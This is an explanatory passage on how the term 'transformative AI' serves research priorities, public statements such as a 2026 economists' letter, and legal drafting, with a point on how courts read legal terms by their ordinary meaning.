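A broad concept of transformative AI works well for deciding what to study, because including a danger that turns out to be small does little harm. It works less well for deciding what to do first. A single date for "transformative AI" could mislead both someone who designs safeguards against coups, who needs to know when AI could replace soldiers and officials, and someone who works on pandemics, who needs to know when AI could help make a virus.

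The public can grasp a comparison with the industrial revolution more easily than a figure for productivity growth. The 2026 statement by economists and AI researchers, as printed in Forbes, uses this comparison without giving a threshold. The signers also separate capability from impact, saying first that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and then that this could transform the economy. They name mass job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity, so readers know what kinds of change the signers have in mind. Readers couldn't learn this from a headline that says only "transformative AI by 2035".

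Laws need more precise language than public statements do. Courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, so a judge might not read "transformative AI" the way forecasters do. A legislature that wants a rule to apply after an attempted coup or a deadly accident should name those events in the law.
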